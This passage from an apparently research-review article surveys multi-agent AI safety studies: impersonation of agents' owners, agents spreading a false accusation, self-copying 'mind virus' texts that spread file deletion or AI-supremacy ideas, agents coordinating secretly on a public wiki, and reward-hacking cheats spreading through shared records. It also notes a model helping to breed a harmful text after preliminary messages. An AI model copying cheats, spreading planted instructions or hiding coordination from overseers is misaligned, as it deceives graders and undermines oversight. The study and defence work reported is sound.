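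The notice and the accusation were both false and meant to spread. The notice was suspicious because it came from a stranger and contained hidden text, while the accusation was in plain language and appeared to come from Ash's owner. Ju and colleagues had found that simulated agents were less likely to adopt insulting falsehoods than ordinary falsehoods, but Ash passed on a serious accusation once it appeared to have its owner's authority.

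Shapira had used a weakness that the researchers found earlier. When somebody changed their display name to the owner's during a conversation, Ash noticed that the account's identification number had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Sharing a warning between channels might have prevented some of the damage.

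### Two agents with one source

In a different impersonation, the researcher Gabriele Sarti e-mailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's e-mail and Discord accounts. Both agents recognised an attempt at manipulation and refused to cooperate. They then asked for confirmation on Discord, where the owner's account replied that he was still their creator. Both took this as proof, and one called their agreement with each other "good redundancy".

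They were right, and had some good reasons. The message was urgent and asked them to distrust established contacts. The reply on Discord, however, told them almost nothing, because somebody who had stolen the account would have sent the same reply. In probability terms, evidence should change the odds that the account was genuine by this factor:

P(reply | genuine account) / P(reply | stolen account)

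Both probabilities are close to one, so the factor is also about one. If Doug had thought there was a 10% chance that the account was stolen, it should still have thought so after the reply. Mira's agreement added no evidence, because Mira had read the same reply. If Doug had treated Mira's verdict as independent evidence, five times as likely if the account was genuine as if it was stolen, its odds that the account was genuine would have risen from 9:1 to 45:1. Its estimated chance of theft would have fallen to about 2%, although neither agent had learned anything new.

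A useful check would have involved something outside the disputed accounts, such as a person who could speak to the owner directly, but the agents had no easy way to do this. They also rejected the other proofs of identity that Sarti offered. Doug pointed out that accepting them would let the claimant decide what counted as proof. But refusing such proofs would also have left a real owner who had lost his accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust.

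Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, sets out the general problem mathematically. Let Θ be the truth about some question and E a body of evidence about it. If agents write all their reports from E alone, the reports together cannot contain more information about Θ than E does:

I(Θ; reports) ≤ I(Θ; E)

Bara calls a new report Z an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about Θ to the reports R that a system already has. Formally, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. As with the certificate note, this can happen without any fake accounts.

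Bara tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read synthetic documents. A program combined the model's reports into an estimate with a range that was supposed to contain the true value. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same evidence, which the program treated as independent. The range had narrowed much more than the estimate's accuracy justified. This overconfidence went away when Bara kept the number of reports fixed and drew them from more independent sources.

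A second reader of the same document can still be useful if the first misread it. The benefit is small when both tend to make the same mistakes, and in Bara's experiment the correlation between readers' errors was 0.719. In a simple model where every pair of readers has the same correlation ρ, m readings are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent readings. With ρ at 0.719, two readings are worth 1.16 and 32 are worth only 1.37. Even a perfect reader would repeat any mistake in the document itself.

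Doug and Mira used the same model, which makes shared mistakes more likely, but using different models may help less than expected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions had few possible answers.

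A shared store needs a record of where each report came from, because it cannot solve this by looking for near-identical entries. Bara tried an automatic method that grouped similar reports to estimate how many separate sources they came from. Changing only how the reports presented the evidence shifted the average number of groups by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by just 0.040. Two independent witnesses can use nearly the same words, and agents can also describe a single event in very different ways.

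Having another agent review the reports doesn't necessarily help either. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave five agents the same truthful posts, which together suggested a rumour that none of the posts established. In one example, posts about a siege in Sydney gave a count of 13 people alongside reports of hostages. Three of the five agents accepted that there were 13 hostages, and so did a sixth agent acting as judge. Across 1,090 rumours, acceptance stayed above 50% after a majority vote or a judge's review. A monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim improved the accuracy of the agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

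In experiments reported in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents sometimes kept passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. Adding observers who had no first-hand evidence made the groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but did not lead them to the correct one. The paper recommends recording whether an agent saw something itself or heard it from another agent.

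### A warning from first-hand experience

Doug and Mira had better reason to agree when they compared notes about Natalie Shapira, who had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, their owner sent a routine reminder to check their e-mail, and each agent posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. They discussed the summaries without being told to.

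Doug noticed that Shapira had followed the same pattern with both agents. She started with a conversation about research, then asked to see lists of files, and finally asked them to move a file. Doug warned Mira that Shapira was probing their systems. Mira asked their owner for guidance, but in the same discussion it accepted Doug's argument and said it would stop complying with such requests from Shapira.

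Each agent had directly seen only one approach by Shapira, so they had to combine their records to see that she was repeating herself. Mira could also compare Doug's warning with its memory of her requests. The agents shared a model and an owner, as they had when they relied on the Discord reply, but this time each contributed an observation the other lacked.

Mira may not have kept the useful lesson, since Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in its memory files. The first version of their paper said that the agents "updated their behavior", but the revised version says that they attempted to. Ash did save the link to the constitution, the harmful lesson, in its memory.

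If Mira had saved the policy, Doug would have had a lasting influence on how Mira treated a particular person. Shapira and colleagues question whether agents should have this much influence over one another, and whether such changes should require the owner's approval. Doug's suspicion was justified, but a mistaken warning could have spread in the same way. This case inspired the false accusation that the researchers later got Ash to broadcast.

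### What made some of the teaching useful

Ash explained the constitution to other agents as readily as Doug explained how to download a paper. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sharing can spread vulnerabilities along with capabilities, so an agent cannot judge a lesson by how helpful the teacher seems.

Mira could easily test Doug's advice without relying on his word by trying to download a paper, and a failed download did no harm. Ash could not test a list of banned members this way. The list was a rule, which should bind Ash only if its author had the right to make it, and Taglicht had no such right. Asking the owner before removing anyone would have been a better check than examining how reasonable the list sounded. Ash also needed to verify the emergency, which was false, before acting on it, because Ash could not take the accusation back from everyone who had already read it.

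Who had control after the lesson also mattered. Once Mira had a working address, Doug could not silently change what Mira had learned, but Taglicht could rewrite the constitution at any time.

OpenClaw's default settings now let agents on the same gateway message one another, and let those running outside a sandbox read one another's sessions. These defaults are intended for situations where everyone involved trusts one another, and owners can restrict which agents communicate. Cutting off communication altogether would block warnings like Doug's as well as links like the one Ash shared.

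## Self-spreading ideas written into agents' files

Ash shared the outsider's constitution with other agents unprompted, but Shapira and colleagues saw this happen only once. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily an idea can pass from one agent's files to another's through ordinary conversation, and how many times in a row it can do so.

In this study, a mind virus is an idea that an agent tries to pass on once it has adopted it. The agents had to choose to write the idea down, so its spread depended on persuasion. In Agent Smith and Prompt Infection, by contrast, memory systems saved incoming pictures and messages automatically. Some of the ideas in this study were ideologies, and others called for a particular action on the agent's computer.

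The researchers optimised the texts that carried the ideas. A language model drafted several versions, tests showed which spread best, and the model revised those over many generations. The results therefore show what optimised texts can do, but not how often such texts would arise by accident.

### Six agents on one software project

One set-up used a team of six coding agents that shared a workspace and had 30 turns each. Five of them took tasks from a common queue, sent private messages and kept notes in their own MEMORY.md files. The researchers put the idea in the sixth agent's instructions and gave that agent only a messaging tool, so it could get the idea into the others' files only by persuading them to write it there.

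Two of the ideas, protecting whales and taking the welfare of AI systems seriously, were fairly benign. The two harmful ones were the global dominance of one country (with separate versions for China, America and Germany) and AI rule over humans.

Near the end, each agent received a system alert that its context was about to disappear and had one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the memory files from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the idea, counted as infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues relied on the memory files because agents sometimes played along in messages without adopting the idea, and questions after the session confused some models.

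The scoring was so strict that an agent that retold a whale story and asked others to pass it on scored only 1, although this would have helped the idea spread. The scoring was also uneven. A 3 for AI welfare required concrete proposals, such as specific protections, while a statement promoting machine supremacy could earn a 3 for that idea. This unevenness probably favoured the harmful idea, so it does not explain why harmful ideas generally did worse.

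In this set-up, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B took up the harmful idea, AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never did. The benign idea, AI welfare, spread on every model except DeepSeek, which failed to write it into memory, apparently because it lacked the skill. Of the three models that resisted AI supremacy, Haiku was tested most thoroughly, because the researchers tried to breed harmful texts that would work on it and failed every time. They then bred the texts only on Gemini, so none were adapted to Sonnet or GPT-5.4.

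Adoption also depended on which agents could message each other. In one version the infected agent could message everyone, and in the other it could message only one colleague, who could message the rest. Adoption was much lower in the second version because the colleague usually failed to pass the idea on. The researchers had bred the texts in the fully connected team, where an idea could reach everyone without a second agent passing it on.

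Teams that did adopt an idea neglected their work for it. Haiku agents designed software for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no e-mail. Gemini agents that adopted the AI supremacy idea wrote manifestos and edited start-up scripts so that the text would reappear. They also often discussed converting or excluding colleagues who had not joined, even when both agents in the conversation had started without the idea. More serious steps were rare. An agent probed the surrounding cloud system in one trial out of 20.

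### Pairs of agents that forget each meeting

The second set-up, the virus chain, was a simplified model of a large network in which agents meet briefly and then forget the conversation. Each agent had its own isolated computer and kept only its files between sessions. The researchers followed OpenClaw's design and gave each agent an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md with OpenClaw's default text. Only SOUL.md loaded automatically, so the agent had to open its other files itself.

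A chain began with one agent whose SOUL.md contained only the idea. It met several clean agents in separate conversations, with ten turns for each participant. In the tests of action texts, a language model then examined each clean agent's files and counted the agent as infected if they contained both the idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it at its next start. The conversations were then wiped and the infected agents paired with new clean ones, and each such step is called a hop. The researchers kept the number of meetings per hop fixed, because following every infection would have multiplied it each time. The share of clean agents infected at each hop estimates the chance that one meeting passes the idea on.

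Four of the texts called for actions: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly labelling the user's code, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After a small drop at the second hop, their infection rates stayed roughly constant. An attempt to breed a text that made agents leak secrets had some success on Gemini but failed completely on Haiku.

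Some agents saved the installation text in their files but inspected the script before running it, so fewer carried out the action exactly as instructed. As in Agent Smith, monitoring only for the harmful result would have missed some of the agents carrying the text.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even the first agent, which had the text in its own SOUL.md, refused to follow it, removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, although less so when its SOUL.md started empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so general ability was a poor predictor of resistance.

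GPT-5.4's result here is more worrying because the model had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team. The successful action texts presented the requested actions as useful, and a model that recognises an extreme ideology may still accept what looks like routine maintenance. For shared lessons, judging requests that look routine matters more than recognising extreme ideology, since most lessons are about routine work.

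### The advantage of a file that loads at every start

Most infected agents copied the action texts into SOUL.md, but some put them in other files. The table shows what happened when these agents met their next partners.

| Where the spreader kept the text | Share of later spreaders | Target infected | Spreader failed to pass it on | Target did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, first agent in the chain | n/a | 61% | 1% | 38% |
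| SOUL.md, later agents | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Spreaders with the text in SOUL.md infected 55% of their targets. Those with it in an ordinary file infected 17%, mainly because they seldom tried to spread it. They often overlooked the text or dismissed its instructions when they next started. When they did raise the subject, they succeeded a little over half the time, compared with about 71% for the SOUL.md group.

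The gap may overstate the file's effect, because the researchers did not assign agents to the two groups. Agents that kept the text out of SOUL.md may have been less convinced by it. The breeding process also gave higher scores to texts that reached SOUL.md, so it selected texts suited to that route. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that at least one ideological text, on AI welfare, spread just as well through additional files. Making SOUL.md read-only would block the best route for these action texts, but an attacker could breed others for the files that remained writable.

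The figures also give a rough condition for large-scale spread. Averaging over both kinds of spreader, the chance p that one meeting infects the target is

p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

If each infected agent meets k clean ones and infects each with probability p, it infects kp of them on average. New infections increase from one generation to the next if kp is greater than 1, so k must be greater than 1/p, or about two. The threshold would be 1.8 contacts for SOUL.md infections alone and about six for infections in other files alone.

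This calculation assumes that the 88% and 12% shares recur in every generation. If agents infected by file carriers tended to become file carriers, the two groups would need separate calculations. It also assumes that every contact is a full conversation with a clean agent, that one meeting does not affect the next, and that nobody removes the text before the carrier has had its k meetings. Growth would also slow as clean agents became scarcer, as in Lee and Tiwari's towns.

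The value of p comes from texts that had already proved successful, in experiments that mostly used two susceptible models. If half the agents in a population were as resistant as Sonnet 4.6, p would fall to about 0.25 and the threshold would double to four contacts. Even above the threshold, an outbreak can die out by chance. Suppose each carrier meets exactly three clean agents and infects each with probability 0.5. The probability q that an outbreak starting from one carrier eventually dies out satisfies

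q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³

because each of the three meetings must either fail or start a branch that itself dies out. The solution is about 0.24, so roughly one outbreak in four would end without any defence, although the average number of new carriers grows by half in each generation.

### How ideas change in the retelling

An idea can keep spreading while losing its original meaning. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the ideological texts from the coding team in the chain. The texts on AI supremacy and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and the whale text lasted only a few hops. The other three, on AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance, survived ten hops. But when the researchers asked the infected agents questions that should have brought out the ideology, the answers showed little of it, and less at later hops.

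The idea changed as it spread, partly because of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. Agents were often reluctant to replace this file, so they merged the new idea with its guidance about being helpful and resourceful. They also reworded the idea, usually making it milder. By the later hops, a text about American dominance had become an observation that agents depend on a particular kind of computer infrastructure. The share of targets infected did not fall, because the habit of passing something on survived better than the political claim.

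If each retelling kept 90% of the original meaning, only about 35% would remain after ten retellings. Exact copying loses nothing, however long the chain. When the researchers bred new ideological texts in the chain and selected for those that preserved the ideology, the successful ones included instructions to copy at least some of their content exactly. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to overwrite its SOUL.md, while Haiku 4.5 usually kept the copies in separate files. Even so, many texts that preserved their ideology over two hops lost it over longer chains.

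Summarizing can strip the doubt from an honest note, as the certificate example showed, but here rewording also hindered a planted text. A shared store that rewrote every incoming lesson might also break up exact copies. However, a single false fact could survive with much less of its original wording than an ideology needs, which would help an attacker who wanted to plant only that fact. Exact copying also leaves identical passages in many agents' files, which makes an outbreak easier to trace.

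Copying errors can occasionally help a text spread. In chains of 20 hops, all four action texts survived. The file-deleting and code-labelling texts stayed mostly unchanged, while the other two accumulated alterations. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings and found that some infected more targets than the originals. At infection rates near 50%, the standard error of such a test is about seven percentage points, and the best of several versions will often have scored well by chance. The researchers also wiped every file except SOUL.md between hops, so the texts could persist only through that file. Still, a long-lived outbreak could plausibly become more contagious without further action by an attacker.

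### Warnings, work and distrust

The most effective protection was a short paragraph at the end of the default SOUL.md. It warned agents that some ideas promote their own spread, and instructed them to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. This stopped the action texts completely. Some agents also cured infected partners by persuading them to rewrite their SOUL.md files, the same way the infection had spread.

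Lee and Tiwari's marking defence had looked perfect too, until they adapted their attack to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their warning in a similar way, by evolving new texts against agents that had it. None of the more than 150 texts, produced over 15 generations, spread beyond one hop, and the few targets that agreed to carry out the action refused to pass the text on. They ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they acknowledge that an attacker might use a stronger technique to make an agent ignore its instructions. The warning was also in a file that agents could edit, although no text in the test kept spreading by means of such an edit.

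The warning works because it targets the request to pass the text on, which these texts cannot easily spread without. It would be less useful against influence that contains no such request, such as the hidden bias that Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) spread through six agents in *Thought Virus*. It also would not stop a bad lesson that reaches many readers directly from a shared store.

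The warning's effect on cooperation is less clear. Safety instructions had made Peigné and colleagues' agents less cooperative, but the mind virus tests did not measure cooperation. Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even benign action texts because it treated self-copying instructions as harmful in themselves. An agent that does this might also refuse to relay a genuine security notice. The warning should interfere little with sharing ordinary lessons, since a store can distribute a lesson without asking each reader to copy it.

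Giving agents work also reduced the spread, mostly by distracting them. Infected agents found files left over from an earlier task, resumed it and did not mention the idea. This protection is fragile, because the text is still in the agent's files and the agent may have no task next time. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more susceptible than those with the default one. A detailed personality did not protect agents from the action texts, and one agent with a pirate persona accepted the installation instructions in pirate dialect.

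Telling agents that they were on a social network lowered infection rates substantially, because they trusted incoming messages less. Lee and Tiwari's sender labels had little effect on their own. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but an agent on a social network can expect messages from strangers, which gives it a reason for doubt that a sender's name does not.

A filter for suspicious vocabulary would be a weaker defence. Many of the bred texts, especially the ideological ones, used mystical or science-fiction language about consciousness, persistence and resonance. The models that wrote the texts used much of this language before any selection, so it mostly reflects their usual style. Removing it usually made harmful ideologies spread less well, but Papadopoulos and colleagues also bred texts that largely avoided it and still spread.

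### Moltbook, simulated and real

In the chain, each carrier was guaranteed the attention of one other agent. On a social network, a post competes with others, and for the idea to spread, an agent that reads it must later write a new post that convinces another agent. To test this safely, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and had six agents fill it with posts and comments. A clean agent then encountered an infected post. If it saved the idea in its files, the researchers wiped its context, moved the platform's clock forward two hours and let it post again.

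In the experiments, no idea spread through ordinary posts beyond the first agent it infected, even when the message was harmless and the agents' SOUL.md files were empty. Some posts infected an agent that read them, but that agent's own posts mixed the idea with themes from surrounding discussions and no longer persuaded other agents.

The researchers had some success only when a program did the copying. They altered the installation script from one of the action texts so that running it replaced the agent's SOUL.md. The infection passed to another agent in about 60% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4. The same text did not work on Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested only one hop, although every infected agent would have started with the same file. An agent that would never adopt a stranger's ideas may still install a stranger's software, and if that software can write to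 SOUL.md, the agent does not need to be persuaded of anything else.

The simulation was small, and agents sometimes recognised the same few names after the reset, which may have made another post seem pointless. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also searched about 1.4 million real Moltbook posts from before 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, which halved the number of posts, and used keywords to select about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for later posts with the same links, the same ten-word sequences or similar meaning.

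In several clusters that at first looked like outbreaks, one agent or a handful had written most of the posts. In the most prominent cluster, a post included an invitation for agents to write in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in future posts. Seven accounts posting at the same regular rate produced most of the traffic. Other agents also posted, but they stopped when the seven did, and there was no sign that any of them had recruited anyone else.

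The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion with instructions for agents to install a package that overwrote their SOUL.md and memory. Activity continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, but humans had also taken an interest in the religion, and some may have directed their agents to join. Other agents made fewer than ten posts containing the installation instruction.

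The search could have missed an idea that used none of the keywords. It covered only public posts, so it could not show whether agents had saved an idea in their files or spread it in private messages. It is good evidence that no explicit, self-copying text spread widely on the public platform in its first months, but weaker evidence about anything less visible.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of Moltbook, helps to explain the result. It analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. The long exchanges that carried ideas along the chain were almost absent. About 13.7% of the agents also showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate content, which suggests that one owner ran several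 of them. The largest operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. Without information about who ran the accounts, a reader could easily mistake this for an idea that had convinced 136 agents.

Zhang and colleagues also used automatic pattern matching to classify replies to manipulative posts. Of these replies, 4.9% complied, 7.5% gave a warning or report, and 17.0% discussed the post as a philosophical question. The classification doesn't show whether agents that complied changed their files, or whether those that replied philosophically were at risk. Still, in many successful chains, the first agent also persuaded its partner by making the idea interesting.

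The scores on these posts are much less informative. Manipulative posts averaged about six times the score of normal ones, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the platform rewarding attacks. But the highest-scoring post had 730,718 points on a platform with fewer than 28,000 agents, and another post described a flaw in the voting system and included a program to exploit it. Comment counts are probably a better measure of interest, and manipulative posts averaged 8.0 comments, compared with 3.8 for normal ones.

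### How limited the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They argue that an effective text takes effort to produce and may fail on another model, that simple warnings work, and that training against other forms of manipulation also helps. They also point out that an attacker often has easier options. On a public platform, one person with many accounts can reach everyone directly. In a coding team that shares a computer, compromising one agent already gives access to the machine.

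The evidence supports this verdict well for public social networks, since the second hop was the obstacle on both the simulated and real platforms. The argument about effort is less well supported. The researchers' usual method failed to produce a file-deleting text that spread on Haiku 4.5, but Claude Code, a coding assistant, found one by reading the transcripts and revising its attempts. Claude normally refused this task, and the researchers got Opus 4.6 to help only after a few preliminary messages. Opus 4.7 was much more cautious. Finding such texts may take less work as models improve, and an attacker can use a model with weaker restrictions.

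The verdict is also harder to apply inside a company, where only a few agents may receive outside messages while others hold valuable permissions. An attacker who wants to reach one particular agent does not need an outbreak that keeps growing. At the chain's average rate of 50%, an idea would get through three meetings in a row 12.5% of the time, and there would be about a 74% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded. The coding team's results give some reason to expect lower rates, since agents with work to do often failed to pass an idea to the next group. However, the researchers had not bred those texts for more than one step.

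Recovery would be difficult once many agents carried the same text. Resetting one agent helps only until it meets the others again. If each meeting with a carrier had a 50% chance of passing on the text, a cleaned agent without a warning would have an 87.5% chance of reinfection after three such meetings. The owner would have to clean most of the agents at about the same time or protect each one as it was reset, which requires knowing which agents are infected.

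An incident that came to light shortly after the paper appeared in August 2026 suggests that owners may not know what their agents are doing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents used a German wiki to coordinate. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, the agents made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, and nobody detected them until late August. Coordination on a shared page does not show that an idea copied itself from one agent's files to another's, so the case does not contradict the Moltbook findings. But these edits were on a public website, and an exchange through private messages and memory files could be even harder to notice.

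## Cheating and weakened safeguards that spread without an attacker

Researchers set out to spread the mind viruses, but agents can also lead one another into breaking rules without anyone intending it, because they read and reuse each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how readily this happens with reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, registering each design and its predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked, and about four-fifths of them ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

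### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench, a collection in which one of each problem's visible tests passes only if the code returns a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example with code that recognised the input and returned the wrong answer. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models checked them without being told which condition each agent had been in.

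Agents saw each other's work through a shared record, a file of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. In many of the experiments, Vaid planted a record containing a cheat that a real agent had written, then changed one feature at a time, such as the label.

### The effect of one accepted cheat

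Luna agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

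Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. That gap may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents were not randomly assigned to see one. Teams without cheats may have been working on problems where cheating was harder. The planted records allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

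| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, though it took little to get Luna to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat, so a capable model can read a teammate's cheat without copying it.

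### Rejections and warnings

Agents copied the same cheating code much less often when the record labelled it as rejected, but most still copied it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats with the reviewer's labels, and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated anyway. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

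In all these cases, the cheat could still be read. A shared store that keeps rejected entries for openness may therefore give agents worked examples of cheating. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops the spread.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the record had accepted the cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it. A second warning also helped. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

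Where a warning appears may also matter. When an honest agent's explanation of why it had stopped work appeared as a note in the record, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. This is a concern for shared stores, where warnings are usually notes attached to entries. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

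### New tasks and larger networks

Cheating carried over to new tasks, but mainly within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem cheated on a second one 70% of the time, even though the second problem's record was empty. Agents whose first record was also empty cheated 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. With 168 agents in each group, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Shared memory is more like these notes than like a continuing conversation, and the notes carried over little or no cheating.

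Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%.

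The planted cheater cannot have caused most of that initial 11%, since its six neighbours made up at most about 3% of the agents that were free to choose. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest work fail can be enough to start the cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none did when shown an empty record. None of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem, a third of the total, broke the rule. The evidence of spread within networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and a different task may not produce it.

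### Cheats that outlast the first cheater

A cheat that nobody had planted also spread among 100 agents that Google DeepMind had set to work on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker and saved the discovery in its own memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform automatically added any proof that passed the checker to a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents solved 37 problems honestly, then used the cheat to get through the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to enforce the rules.

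Agents that adopt a shared cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about the OpenAI agents that coordinated on a message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and the board may have attracted them because it justified what they were doing. This explanation applies less to Vaid's planted records, which showed a cheat to agents that had not gone looking for it.

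Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied whether cheating continues after the model that started it is gone. They trained small open-weight models with a flawed grader until the models learned to bypass it, then gave other models the code that had passed as reference material. With ten such references from one of the trained models, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed cheats, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and received an error report, it cheated in 24.9% of those cases. The ranking of developers is nearly the reverse of Vaid's, so a model's good record in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

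In a further test, each agent passed its successful submissions to the next, and the original cheater took part only at the start. Suppose a small fraction x of the successful submissions are cheats, and each agent reads k of them. The chance that it sees a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent which sees one cheat produces another, and u the chance that an agent which sees none succeeds honestly. About kxθ of the attempts then produce new cheats and about u produce honest successes, so the fraction of cheats changes at each step by the factor

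R = kθ/u

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and fades if it is below. Suppose, using invented numbers, that k is 5 and θ is 0.1. If agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If they solve only 30%, R is about 1.7 and cheating grows, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat than before. Agents also have the most reason to consult a shared store when problems are hard.

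Honest successes diluted the cheats along the chains on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks several models kept cheating after the source was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one type of cheat became more common along the chain, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive. The ideologies in the mind virus chains, by contrast, had grown milder as they were retold. This is probably because the grader in the cheating chains discarded versions that failed, so only working ones were passed on.

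Code review reduced the number of cheats that got through, but the reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed grader.

### Imitation, permission or a change in disposition

An agent might copy a cheat because it shows a method that works, or because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed. Exposure to the cheat might instead make the agent more inclined to cheat in general. Correcting the cheat's label should help if agents copy it because it seems allowed, but if they copy it because it works, the code itself has to be removed. Neither measure would be enough if agents have become more inclined to cheat in general.

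Vaid gives good evidence that agents treat acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. One sentence about acceptance led lone agents to cheat when they had nothing to imitate, and changing only the label on identical code changed how often agents copied it. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real cause. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for signs that it represented cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result adds little.

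Permission cannot explain two results, and imitation fits them better. Agents copied cheats recorded as rejected, and a working cheat with no author or label raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

Some agents may also have taken the acceptance as evidence that the test was right. When the record included a statement that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% with GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% with Luna. An agent that believed the test was right would still have broken the rule by writing a special case for it, but its mistake would have been partly factual.

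The evidence for a lasting change in the models' disposition is weak. Their weights stayed fixed, and the tendency largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over. The 70% figure may only reflect that, within one conversation, the agent could still see its own earlier cheat.

### Useful experience that weakens refusals

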